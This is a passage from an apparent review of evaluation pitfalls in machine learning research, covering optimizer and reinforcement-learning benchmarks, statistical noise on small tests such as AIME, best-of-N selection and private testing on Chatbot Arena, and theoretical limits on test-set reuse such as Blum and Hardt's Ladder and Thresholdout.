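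Finished runs can mislead too if they are much shorter than the runs people care about. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter model for six lengths of time. Lion with a weight decay of 0.5 beat AdamW with 0.1 at every length except the longest. AdamW also did better with 0.5 in the shorter runs, so a short test with unequal weight decay would have made Lion look better than it was. In a larger model, SOAP beat AdamW at the standard amount of data, but AdamW overtook it in longer training. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that among matrix-based optimizers, Muon was best at 1 to 4 times the standard amount of data, but SOAP and Kron passed it at 8 times.

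### Choosing data in reinforcement learning

After this first stage of training, developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a popular algorithm, has the model write several answers to each problem and scores each answer relative to the others. Many papers propose better ways to choose or weight the answers, such as dropping problems that the model always or never solves. These papers often change the model, the prompts or other settings at the same time.

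Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex-RL*, tested eight of these methods in one fixed GRPO recipe. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with 12 seeds per method and averaged its scores over 12 benchmarks in mathematics, logic and science. Uniform sampling, which uses every answer with equal weight, raised the average from 42.01 to 49.77, a gain of 7.76 points (95% confidence interval 7.28 to 8.25). The eight methods' differences from uniform sampling ranged from −0.90 to +0.08 points, and all eight confidence intervals included zero. The selection method that led after three seeds was below uniform sampling after all 12.

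This does not prove that the methods are equivalent to uniform sampling. One method's interval included zero but ran from −3.28 to +1.57. To show equivalence, researchers choose a margin in advance and check that the whole interval lies inside it. With a margin of one point either way, only two of the eight methods would pass. Liang and colleagues also tested three methods that change the mix of subjects during training. One scored 0.61 points above a fixed mix, with an interval from −0.02 to 1.25, so a gain of a full point is plausible.

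The fixed recipe can also put some methods at a disadvantage. A method that discards half of the answers learns from less text at each step, and it might do better with longer training or a different learning rate. Liang and colleagues do not rule out gains under such conditions. Their result is strong evidence that adding one of these methods to a working recipe does not bring a large improvement, but weaker evidence about how well each would perform with its own tuning.

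The choice of benchmarks also affected the ranking. Liang and colleagues compared nine versions of a related model by their average over all 12 benchmarks and by their average over six that were mostly mathematics and included no logic. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so a method that ranked high on one tended to rank slightly lower on the other.

### Errors by the re-evaluators

People who re-test methods also have to choose settings, and they can choose badly for some methods. The two large optimizer studies disagree about which alternatives are best. Semenov and colleagues trained 2,900 models and put AdEMAMix and MARS first at 720 million parameters, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than MARS but did not test AdEMAMix.

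Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Small batches give noisy gradients, and AdEMAMix and MARS reduce the noise by combining gradients from different steps. This helps less when a large batch has already averaged the noise away. Semenov and colleagues used batches of 16,000 to 262,000 tokens for their smallest model, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. But batch size does not explain the ranking of MARS very well. In Semenov and colleagues' runs, MARS did poorly with the smallest batches, improved as the batches grew, and came second with batches of a million tokens.

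Differences in learning rate may matter more. At 720 million parameters, Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, some carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked best at 520 million parameters. When Semenov and colleagues tried five learning rates on a small model, their version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest of the five, so its best value may be higher.

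Wen and colleagues' finding that the speedup fades in larger models is also in dispute. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimizer on a model of 190 million parameters, then used a separate rule for each optimizer to set the learning rate and weight decay of larger models. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, a related method, kept a speedup of about 1.4 times in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The speedup quickly disappeared when they kept the same settings as the models grew. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works for AdamW, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 times in the largest model.

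Small tuning errors have large effects because loss falls very slowly as computation grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in computation about 20 times as large. A loss that is 2% too high because of poor settings therefore looks like a 40% difference in computation, which is as large as the advantage of the best new optimizers.

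Wen and colleagues fit separate settings for Muon but adjusted only its learning rate as the models grew. Qiu and colleagues found that its weight decay should also shrink as models get wider. The only full search at 1.2 billion parameters was for AdamW, so it would not have revealed poor settings for Muon, which would have made Muon's speedup appear to fade as models grew. Qiu and colleagues used smaller batches and only the standard amount of data, so their result does not settle the question either. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that Muon's best learning rate changes more with model width than Adam's does. In one experiment, settings carried over from a small model were clearly worse than the best ones for a large model, but in another they were nearly as good.

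The same difficulty affects much smaller models. RelArena, the software used for the re-run in which RelGNN lost nearly 450 Elo points, tried ten configurations of RelGNN per task. The settings released by RelGNN's inventors allow more than 25,000 combinations, and *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* found no explanation of how they had chosen among them. Even trying ten configurations improved RelGNN on 15 of 21 tasks, so a longer search might have recovered some of the loss. Limited tuning is less likely to explain RelGT's loss of about 200 points, because the re-run closely followed its inventors' code and tuning procedure.

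The original comparisons were also unequal. The RelGNN and RelGT papers tuned their own methods but compared them with scores from an untuned GraphSAGE. RelArena declares its own conflict of interest, because its developers' model ranks first among those tuned under the standard procedure.

### What a fair tuning budget would be

Giving every method the same number of trials favors methods with few settings. Nine trials covered every configuration in RelGT's original tuning, while ten covered less than 0.04% of RelGNN's possible combinations. Giving methods equal computing time favors fast ones. On one task, tuning RelGT took more than 40 hours, while a simple method based on decision trees needed less than 30 seconds. RelArena uses between 3 and 30 trials per method and aims to keep each task under 24 hours. It says it has largely settled how to tune methods fairly, but not how much tuning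 to allow.

The right amount of tuning depends on the claim. If researchers claim that one method's best performance is better than another's, they should tune both until further trials stop helping, as Wen and colleagues did for their smaller models. If the claim is about what an ordinary user will get, both methods should have the same limited amount of computation, and the computation used for tuning should count as part of what each method requires. Reporting each method's score with default settings next to its tuned score, as RelArena does, helps readers assess both kinds of claim. Researchers should widen the search whenever the best value is at the edge of the range.

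When models are too large to tune directly, researchers scale up settings from smaller models, and the rule they use to do this becomes part of the tuning. Each method then needs its own rule and its own check that the rule works. In a check that took fairly little compute, Qiu and colleagues doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay of their larger models and confirmed that the loss did not improve for any of the four optimizers. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) proposes measuring how well such a rule fits, and whether larger models become more or less sensitive to errors in the settings.

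Who does the tuning also matters, because inventors know their own method best and have little reason to spend weeks tuning a rival method. Nado and colleagues proposed competitions in which the inventors of an optimizer do not know all the test tasks in advance. They pointed to a working group that later ran one, AlgoPerf. Wen and colleagues say AlgoPerf's results agree with their own finding that matrix-based optimizers train faster than AdamW.

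## Small tests, random variation and reporting the best run

Two equally tuned methods can still differ in score by chance. Researchers can add to the difference, often without meaning to, by running a method several times and publishing the best result.

### The standard error of a score

If a model's expected score is p, its score on n randomly drawn questions varies around p with a standard error of

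standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the score lands within two standard errors of p.

AIME 2024, a popular benchmark for reasoning models, consists of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. For a model that gets 30% right, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy therefore runs from about 14% to 46%.

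Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Reducing it to one point for this model would take 2,100 questions. Even SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, has a standard error of 1.8 points for a model that solves 80% of them. That is more than twice the median gain per new record on the benchmark in 2025.

### Repeated runs and the choice of questions

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Averaging over K runs reduces this variation but leaves the test just as small. Write pᵢ for the model's chance of solving question i. The squared standard error of the average is

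(variance of the pᵢ) / n + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (nK)

The term on the left comes from the choice of questions and does not contain K. With a single run, the two terms add up to p(1 − p)/n, as before.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B ten times on AIME 2024. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. With these figures, the formula gives the following standard errors, in points.

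| Runs averaged | From the runs | From the questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

DeepSeek, which made the model, reports averages over 64 runs. These averages measure very precisely how the model does on these 30 problems, but they barely improve the estimate of how it would do on other competition problems, which is usually what readers want to know.

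### Comparing models on the same questions

A hard set of questions lowers every model's score, so two models that take the same test share much of their luck. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the questions on which the models differ. If b questions were solved by model A alone and c by model B alone, then

difference = (b − c) / n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose model A scores 72% and model B scores 70% on the same 500 questions. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is 2.9 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that A is better. But if the models disagree on just 20 questions, 15 of which only A solved, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, and the lead is more than twice that. If they disagree on 200 questions, with A solving 105 and B solving 95, comparing them question by question barely reduces the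 standard error. Researchers need to keep each model's result on every question to do this calculation.

Even a paired comparison has little statistical power on a very small test. Suppose models A and B differ on five questions, and A gets all five right. Five flips of a fair coin would all land the same way one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. With one run per model, A therefore needs a lead of at least six questions on AIME 2024, or 20 percentage points, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

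### How much the scores of nine reasoning models move

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how far a score can shift without any change to the model. They tested nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, all trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The tests were AIME 2024, 40 problems from another competition (AMC 2023) and MATH500, which has 500 problems. The metric was Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt. The table gives the largest shifts they report.

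| What they changed | Largest shift |
|---|---|
| Seed, 20 runs per model | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| top_p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Hardware, five computing clusters | 8 points |
| Harness, two compared | 4.5 points |

Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the variation between seeds as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure must be closer to the distance between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed 9.1 points with 30 independent answers. None of the standard deviations in their later results exceeds that limit.

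Temperature sets how readily a model picks less likely tokens, and top_p restricts the choice to the most likely ones. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. These settings vary between papers, so two papers can report quite different scores for the same model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best values for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks.

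The effect of hardware is the most surprising, since the same model with the same settings should behave the same way on any machine. Scores for OpenRS, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, varied by up to 8 points between clusters, and those for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 6, even though each score was averaged over several seeds. Chance explains part of this. If each average covered ten runs, five such averages would typically span four or five points even on identical machines.

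To test the effect of the evaluation harness, the researchers ran two models in both lighteval and evalchemy, with three seeds each. One model scored 26.6 in both. The other scored 22.2 in lighteval and 17.7 in evalchemy, but three runs are too few to tell whether that difference is due to chance. Scores fell more predictably when the harness cut off long answers and, for models trained to follow instructions, when it left out the prompt format they had learned.

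### Ten runs under one protocol

They then re-tested published models under one protocol, using the same harness, the same type of rented machine and settings suited to each model. They ran ten seeds for the small competition tests and three for the larger benchmarks. AIME 2025, which has another 30 problems, was new when most of these models appeared. The first model in each group of the table is the one the others started from, except in the last group, where it is the one the others are compared with.

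| Model | Added training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | – | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
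| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| Bespoke Stratos | Supervised fine-tuning | 20.3 | 18.0 | 84.7 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks. In the re-run, Open-RS1 scored 28.9 on AIME 2024, and its starting model scored 28.7. DeepScaleR still gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024, 8.0 on AIME 2025 and 2.9 on MATH500.

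The models between these two are harder to judge. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for STILL-3, but it averaged 6.0 points more than its starting model on AIME 2024. The standard error of that difference, based on variation between runs, is only 2.3 points, so STILL-3 is probably better on the 30 problems in that test. Its lead on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 was 1.7 points, so there is little sign that it is better at competition mathematics in general.

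Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such differences between the two years as overfitting by reinforcement learning. The evidence is strong for LIMR, which gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and lost 0.9 on AIME 2025, although leaked questions can produce the same pattern. The evidence is much weaker for FastCuRL, whose gains of 7.6 and 4.7 points are too close to tell apart with ten runs.

Gains from supervised fine-tuning, which here means training on worked solutions written by a larger model, carried over better. OpenThinker was 18.2 points ahead of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2024 and 18.7 ahead on AIME 2025. The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven because R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned from a larger model's solutions before its reinforcement learning began, so the easiest gains were gone. OpenThinker2, another fine-tuned model, did far better than OpenThinker in both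 years of AIME but scored 81.6 on MATH500, down from OpenThinker's 88.3. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that its developers had selected training data to suit the benchmarks they reported.

In April 2025 they concluded that reliable recipes for reinforcement learning were still lacking, but they were judging only public recipes for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their own results were more favorable for models without earlier training on solutions. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15 points on MATH500. Open Reasoner Zero, which also began from a base model, beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version on five of six benchmarks. In Liang and colleagues' 2026 experiment, plain GRPO also clearly improved a base model of that size.

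Liang and colleagues retrained the model for each seed, so their results also include variation between training runs. The 2025 study by Hochlehnert and colleagues did not measure this variation because it reran finished models.

### The best of N runs

Now suppose a team runs one model N times and reports the highest score. If F(x) is the chance that a single run stays below x, the chance that all N do is F(x)^N. With normally distributed scores, one run beats the mean by more than a standard deviation 16% of the time. The best of ten does so 82% of the time. The expected distance between the best run and the mean grows with N:

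| Number of equal runs | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run above the mean, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

The best of ten runs of the unchanged R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024 would score about 36, which is 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.4 points, above the model's mean. FastCuRL averaged almost exactly that after its extra training.

A team makes the same kind of selection, even without deliberately repeating runs, when it saves several versions of a model during training, tries a few prompts or tests 11 temperatures, and then reports the best score on the test set. Averaging helps because it shrinks the standard deviation that the table multiplies. Choosing a version on a validation set and then scoring it once on the test set removes the problem. Applying the same selection to both sides of a comparison also works if both have the same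 number of attempts and vary equally, but a baseline copied from an earlier paper usually meets neither condition.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selection matters more when a company can make many attempts out of sight. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j depends on the gap between their strengths β:

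P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

On the leaderboard's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, not counting ties.

Singh and colleagues combined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The public records leave out private tests, so they also collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. Some attributions may be wrong, because a model can give the wrong answer about who made it. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

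According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 private variants then made one model public, which ranked second. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta's entry was customized for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators added the downloadable model to the leaderboard separately. More votes on the customized entry would not have shown how good the downloadable model was.

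Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose model variants have an average score of 1200. Testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants. In another simulation, the company with the weaker set of models scored higher than its rival because it could test several privately while the rival entered only one.

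"The Leaderboard Illusion" also tested multiple submissions on the real leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is within ordinary random variation. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it is more likely to reflect a real difference.

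In a point-by-point reply, Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on how much the variants differed, a number Singh and colleagues had chosen. In Arena's own simulation, 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by about 11 points, and the excess faded as new votes came in after release. Arena also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note making the same case, argues that Singh and colleagues' simulation mixed up picking a lucky variant with picking one that voters really prefer. It also says that helping developers find their best model is a proper use of a benchmark.

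An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* provides the information needed to separate luck from real differences. The standard error of a score after n votes is about 347/√n, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants, the appendix estimates that the best score is inflated by 17.7 points, but its formula overestimates the inflation for so few variants. Multiplying the standard error by 2.25, from the table above, gives 14 points, which is fairly close to Arena's 11.

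For variants that differ, the appendix uses a standard deviation of 20 points in true quality as an example. The best of 50 would then score about 47 points above the company's average. On average, the real share of that lead is

(true variance) / (true variance + noise variance) = 20² / (20² + 6.3²) = 0.91

About 43 of the 47 points come from a variant that voters do prefer, and about 4 come from luck. Arena is right that luck explains little once a model has thousands of votes. But a company that enters only one model does not get the 43-point gain, and a ranking of public models does not show how many variants each company tried.

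### Whether a real gain on Arena carries over

A variant chosen because it wins votes on Arena may be no better elsewhere. In a related experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. As the share of Arena conversations rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, increased from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with a language model as judge, so the result does not show that scores on the live leaderboard would rise as much. The objection is fair, but the experiment is still good evidence that a model can improve greatly on this type of prompt without becoming more capable in general.

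It therefore matters who receives the conversations. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena objected that the open-source figure leaves out models such as Llama, which have public weights but more restrictive licenses, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues list those models separately, at 29.7%, which brings their own total for open models to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

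They also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated policy that favored a few companies. Arena points to rules it published in March 2024 and says any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Even if the same rule applied to everyone, large companies could have gained most of the benefit because they have more variants to test.

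Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. They also simulated how such removals affect the ranking, using four models and a mix of tasks that changed halfway through. When one model dropped out at that point, the final order of the four changed, because its results came only from the earlier mix of tasks. The win rates were invented, so the simulation shows that removing models can distort the ranking but not how often it does.

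### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to limit private variants and publish every score. Arena adopted neither proposal but promised to label some scores as provisional. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, which dates from when the site used that name, kept the label until a model had 2,000 new votes after release if its provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applied a "preliminary" label to any model tested anonymously before release, until it had "enough" new votes. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the label and still lets providers test several variants and receive the results privately.

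New votes correct for luck, but only slowly if the old votes stay in the calculation. With 3,000 votes before release and 2,000 after, about three fifths of the original inflation would remain. The current rules also let a provider see results after as few as 1,000 votes, when the standard error is 11 points and the best of ten identical variants would score about 17 points too high. Calculating the public score from new votes alone would remove this inflation at once.

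### Selection across a whole literature

The same arithmetic applies when many research groups each try several ideas and publish the ones that work. In their review of SMOTE, a technique for handling rare classes, Intharah and colleagues found 29 papers that report scores for a new method and plain SMOTE in the same table. The new methods did better in 1,102 comparisons, tied in 100 and did worse in 293.

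If the new methods were no better than SMOTE and the papers reported every result, wins and losses would be about equal. Some of the surplus of wins may be real improvement, but the review also shows how selection could have contributed. Some papers propose several variants of a method and present one as their contribution. In the 43 papers that compare a method with SMOTE dataset by dataset, 19.4% of the listed datasets are missing from the results tables, though three papers account for most of these gaps.

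Intharah and colleagues looked for signs of deliberate selection and found few. Of the 29 papers, 24 report at least one comparison that SMOTE wins. Choosing different variants to represent four of the papers raised the new methods' share of wins only from 79.0% to 79.5%. The researchers had suspected that new methods would win more often on datasets that their inventors had altered or generated, but the methods won 75.3% of decided comparisons on those datasets and 80.1% on original ones.

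None of these checks can detect a variant that performed worse than SMOTE and was never published. Intharah and colleagues also favored highly cited work and leading journals when choosing the review's 76 papers, and an unsuccessful variant is least likely to appear there.

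## How repeated use of one test set can mislead, in theory

Scores on a shared test set can become too high even if every group publishes all its results. Adaptive reuse alone can cause this, because researchers build on ideas that scored well earlier, and some of those ideas only happened to suit the questions in that test. Computer scientists have worked out how large this effect can get in the worst case and how a benchmark's organizer can limit it.

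### Models fixed in advance

Suppose researchers settle on k models before anyone uses the test set, then score all of them on the same n questions. For one model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score is more than ε away from its expected score to 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k models is that far off is at most k times as large. If we allow a total chance of failure d, solving for ε gives

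ε = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n))

With 1,000 models, 10,000 questions and d = 0.05, the limit is √(ln(40,000)/20,000) = 0.023. So with 95% probability, all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of their expected scores. The limit applies to all the models at once, so it also applies to the one that scores highest. It grows slowly with the number of models, from 1.4 points for one model to 3.0 points for a million.

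### Why the limit fails when later models depend on earlier scores

Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder* that this calculation requires the models to be independent of the test questions. A researcher who designs a second model after seeing the first one's score breaks that condition, because the score depends on the questions. This happens even if the questions and answers stay hidden.

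Suppose a researcher tries ten changes to a model, one after another, and keeps each change that raises the test score. The researcher submits only about ten models, but different test questions could have led to different decisions. Ten yes-or-no decisions can lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 final models, and any limit on the gap between test score and true performance has to cover all of them.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generalize this counting in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If everything a researcher has learned from the test set fits into b bits, at most 2ᵇ different models could have resulted, so 2ᵇ replaces k in the formula. After 1,000 yes-or-no answers about a test of 10,000 questions, the limit is 18.7 points instead of 2.3. Exact scores reveal more than yes-or-no answers, so they raise the limit further.

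### A high score from random guesses

A weaker guarantee does not prove that scores will be wrong, but Blum and Hardt showed that they can be, using a procedure that learns nothing about the task. The procedure is applied to a test of n yes-or-no questions with a hidden answer key.

1. Fill in k answer sheets at random, submit them all and note their scores.
2. Keep the sheets that scored above 50%.
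3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept sheets give, and submit the result.

On 10,000 questions, a random sheet typically scores within half a point of 50%, and the sheets above 50% average about 50.4%. Each kept sheet is thus slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given question. A vote among hundreds of kept sheets combines their small advantages, while their independent errors partly cancel. With n questions, each sheet's advantage is on the order of 1/√n. A vote among k sheets multiplies that by about √k, so the final score exceeds 50% by something on the order of √(k/n).

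More precisely, the combined sheet scores about Φ(√(k/(πn))), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The table compares the sheet's gain with the limit for models fixed in advance, for 10,000 questions.

| Submissions | Limit for models fixed in advance | Gain from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 7.1 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 21.4 points |
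| 100,000 | 2.8 points | 46.3 points |

All of the gain is inflation. On new questions, the combined sheet still scores about 50%, like any other random guess.

Blum and Hardt tested the procedure on a simulated competition modeled on the machine learning contests hosted by Kaggle, which computes its public leaderboard from part of the test set and picks the winners on the rest. In the simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. The vote did far better than chance on those labels and no better than chance on the other 8,000. An attacker does not need to know which labels count toward the public score. Rounding the scores to five decimal places does not prevent the attack, because the procedure works as long as the published scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points here.

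A common way of building a classifier can unintentionally have the same effect as submitting random answers. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 variables, all of them pure noise. The analyst picked the 500 variables most strongly correlated with the label in the training data, then checked them on the test set. The analyst dropped those whose correlation was weak or had changed sign, and combined the rest into a simple classifier. No classifier's true accuracy on such data can exceed 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the test set because the analyst had used the same examples to choose the variables and to measure the result.

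### Tests with many possible answers

This kind of overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that with m equally likely answers, an attacker needs at least on the order of m times as many submissions to inflate the score by the same amount. A random guess among 1,000 labels is nearly always wrong, so scoring it reveals little about the correct answers.

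A real attacker would start from a good model instead of random guesses. Feldman and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes. They used an existing classifier to find the images it was least sure about and the labels it rated most likely for each. Restricting the attack to the top two labels brings the problem close to a yes-or-no test. Their best attack raised the score by about 3 points with 5,000 submissions, while random guessing and voting on a yes-or-no test of that size would gain about 7. Feldman and colleagues suspect that well-meaning researchers are unlikely to do anything so elaborate by accident.

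### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish less. A leaderboard has to show how good the best model is, but it does not need an accurate score for every submission. Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses a step size η and works as follows:

1. Compute the new model's score on the hidden test set.
2. If it beats the published record by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new record.
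3. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

Suppose the step is 0.5 points and the record is 80.0. A model that scores 80.3 gets the answer 80.0, and so does one that scores 72. A model that scores 80.7 raises the record to 80.5, and the next model then has to score above 81.0 to raise it again.

The Ladder works because records are rare. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so there can be at most about 1/η records, however many models people submit. To reconstruct everything the leaderboard has published, one needs only the position and value of each record. With a step of 5 points and 1,000 submissions, that takes at most about 360 bits, compared with about 13,300 bits for 1,000 exact scores on a test of 10,000 questions. Putting these bits into the counting rule gives the guarantee. For a well-chosen step, the published record stays within an amount on the order of

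(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the true best so far, with high probability and whatever strategy the submitters follow. The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm.

For tests of ordinary size, the guarantee is weak. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the proof allows an error of about 16 points, more than the 7 points that the vote gains without any protection. The guarantee becomes useful with more submissions. At 10,000 submissions it limits the error to about 17 points, while the unprotected vote gains 21, and at a million submissions the limit is still only about 19.

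The Ladder does much better against the voting attack than it is guaranteed to. Among 1,000 random answer sheets, about 500 score above 50%, but only seven or eight set a new record, even if any improvement counts. The attacker therefore has very few sheets to combine. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the remaining error was no larger than expected from the luckiest of k random sheets.

That simulation used a version of the Ladder with no step size to choose, which publishes a new record only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference between the new model and the old best. Blum and Hardt also used it to re-run a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and no rank in the top ten changed by more than two places. The contest had shown little overfitting, so this is evidence that the Ladder preserves an accurate ranking, but it doesn't test whether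 the Ladder would correct one distorted by overfitting.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later added randomness to the algorithm and improved its error guarantee from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). No method can reduce the error below the order of √(log k / n), because even models fixed in advance have that much error. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) identifies a weakness when participants open several accounts, each with its own record. The number of test examples needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

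*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes a stricter version, in which the organizer publishes no scores during the search and the researcher learns only whether each model beat the record. If the organizer allows at most 50 submissions and seven records on a test of 5,000 examples, the first record is within 2.4 points of its expected score and the seventh within 4.7. The margin is wider for the seventh because there are about 14 million possible combinations of positions for the seven records among the 50 submissions.

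Bertran and colleagues then had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling. Agents that received only this yes-or-no feedback matched or slightly outperformed, on held-out data, agents that saw exact leaderboard scores.

### The reusable holdout

The Ladder protects a ranking, but an analyst may also want to check many other findings, such as whether a variable really predicts an outcome. Dwork and colleagues designed a more general tool for this, the reusable holdout. "Holdout" is another word for the examples kept back from training. The analyst can use the training data freely but can consult the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

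1. The analyst submits any quantity that is an average over examples, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on the training data and on the holdout.
3. If the two values differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the algorithm returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the value holds up.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

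The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any member. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing one example barely changes the probability of any output. An analyst who sees only the algorithm's outputs learns very little about individual holdout examples, so they cannot fit a model to those examples' peculiarities.

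If the organizer publishes exact averages and wants to keep the error below a fixed level, the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of questions an analyst asks. If the organizer adds a suitable amount of noise to the averages, the number of examples only needs to grow roughly as the square root of the number of questions. Equivalently, *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) reports that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of examples. Thresholdout allows even more uses when most findings hold up, since only the failures use up its budget.

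When Dwork and colleagues reran their pure-noise simulation with Thresholdout, the method prevented the false result. In a second simulation, 20 of the 10,000 variables were weakly related to the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier. Both simulations used lower parameter values than the proof requires, so they show that the method can work outside its guarantee, but not how low those values can go.

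### Several criteria and many possible winners

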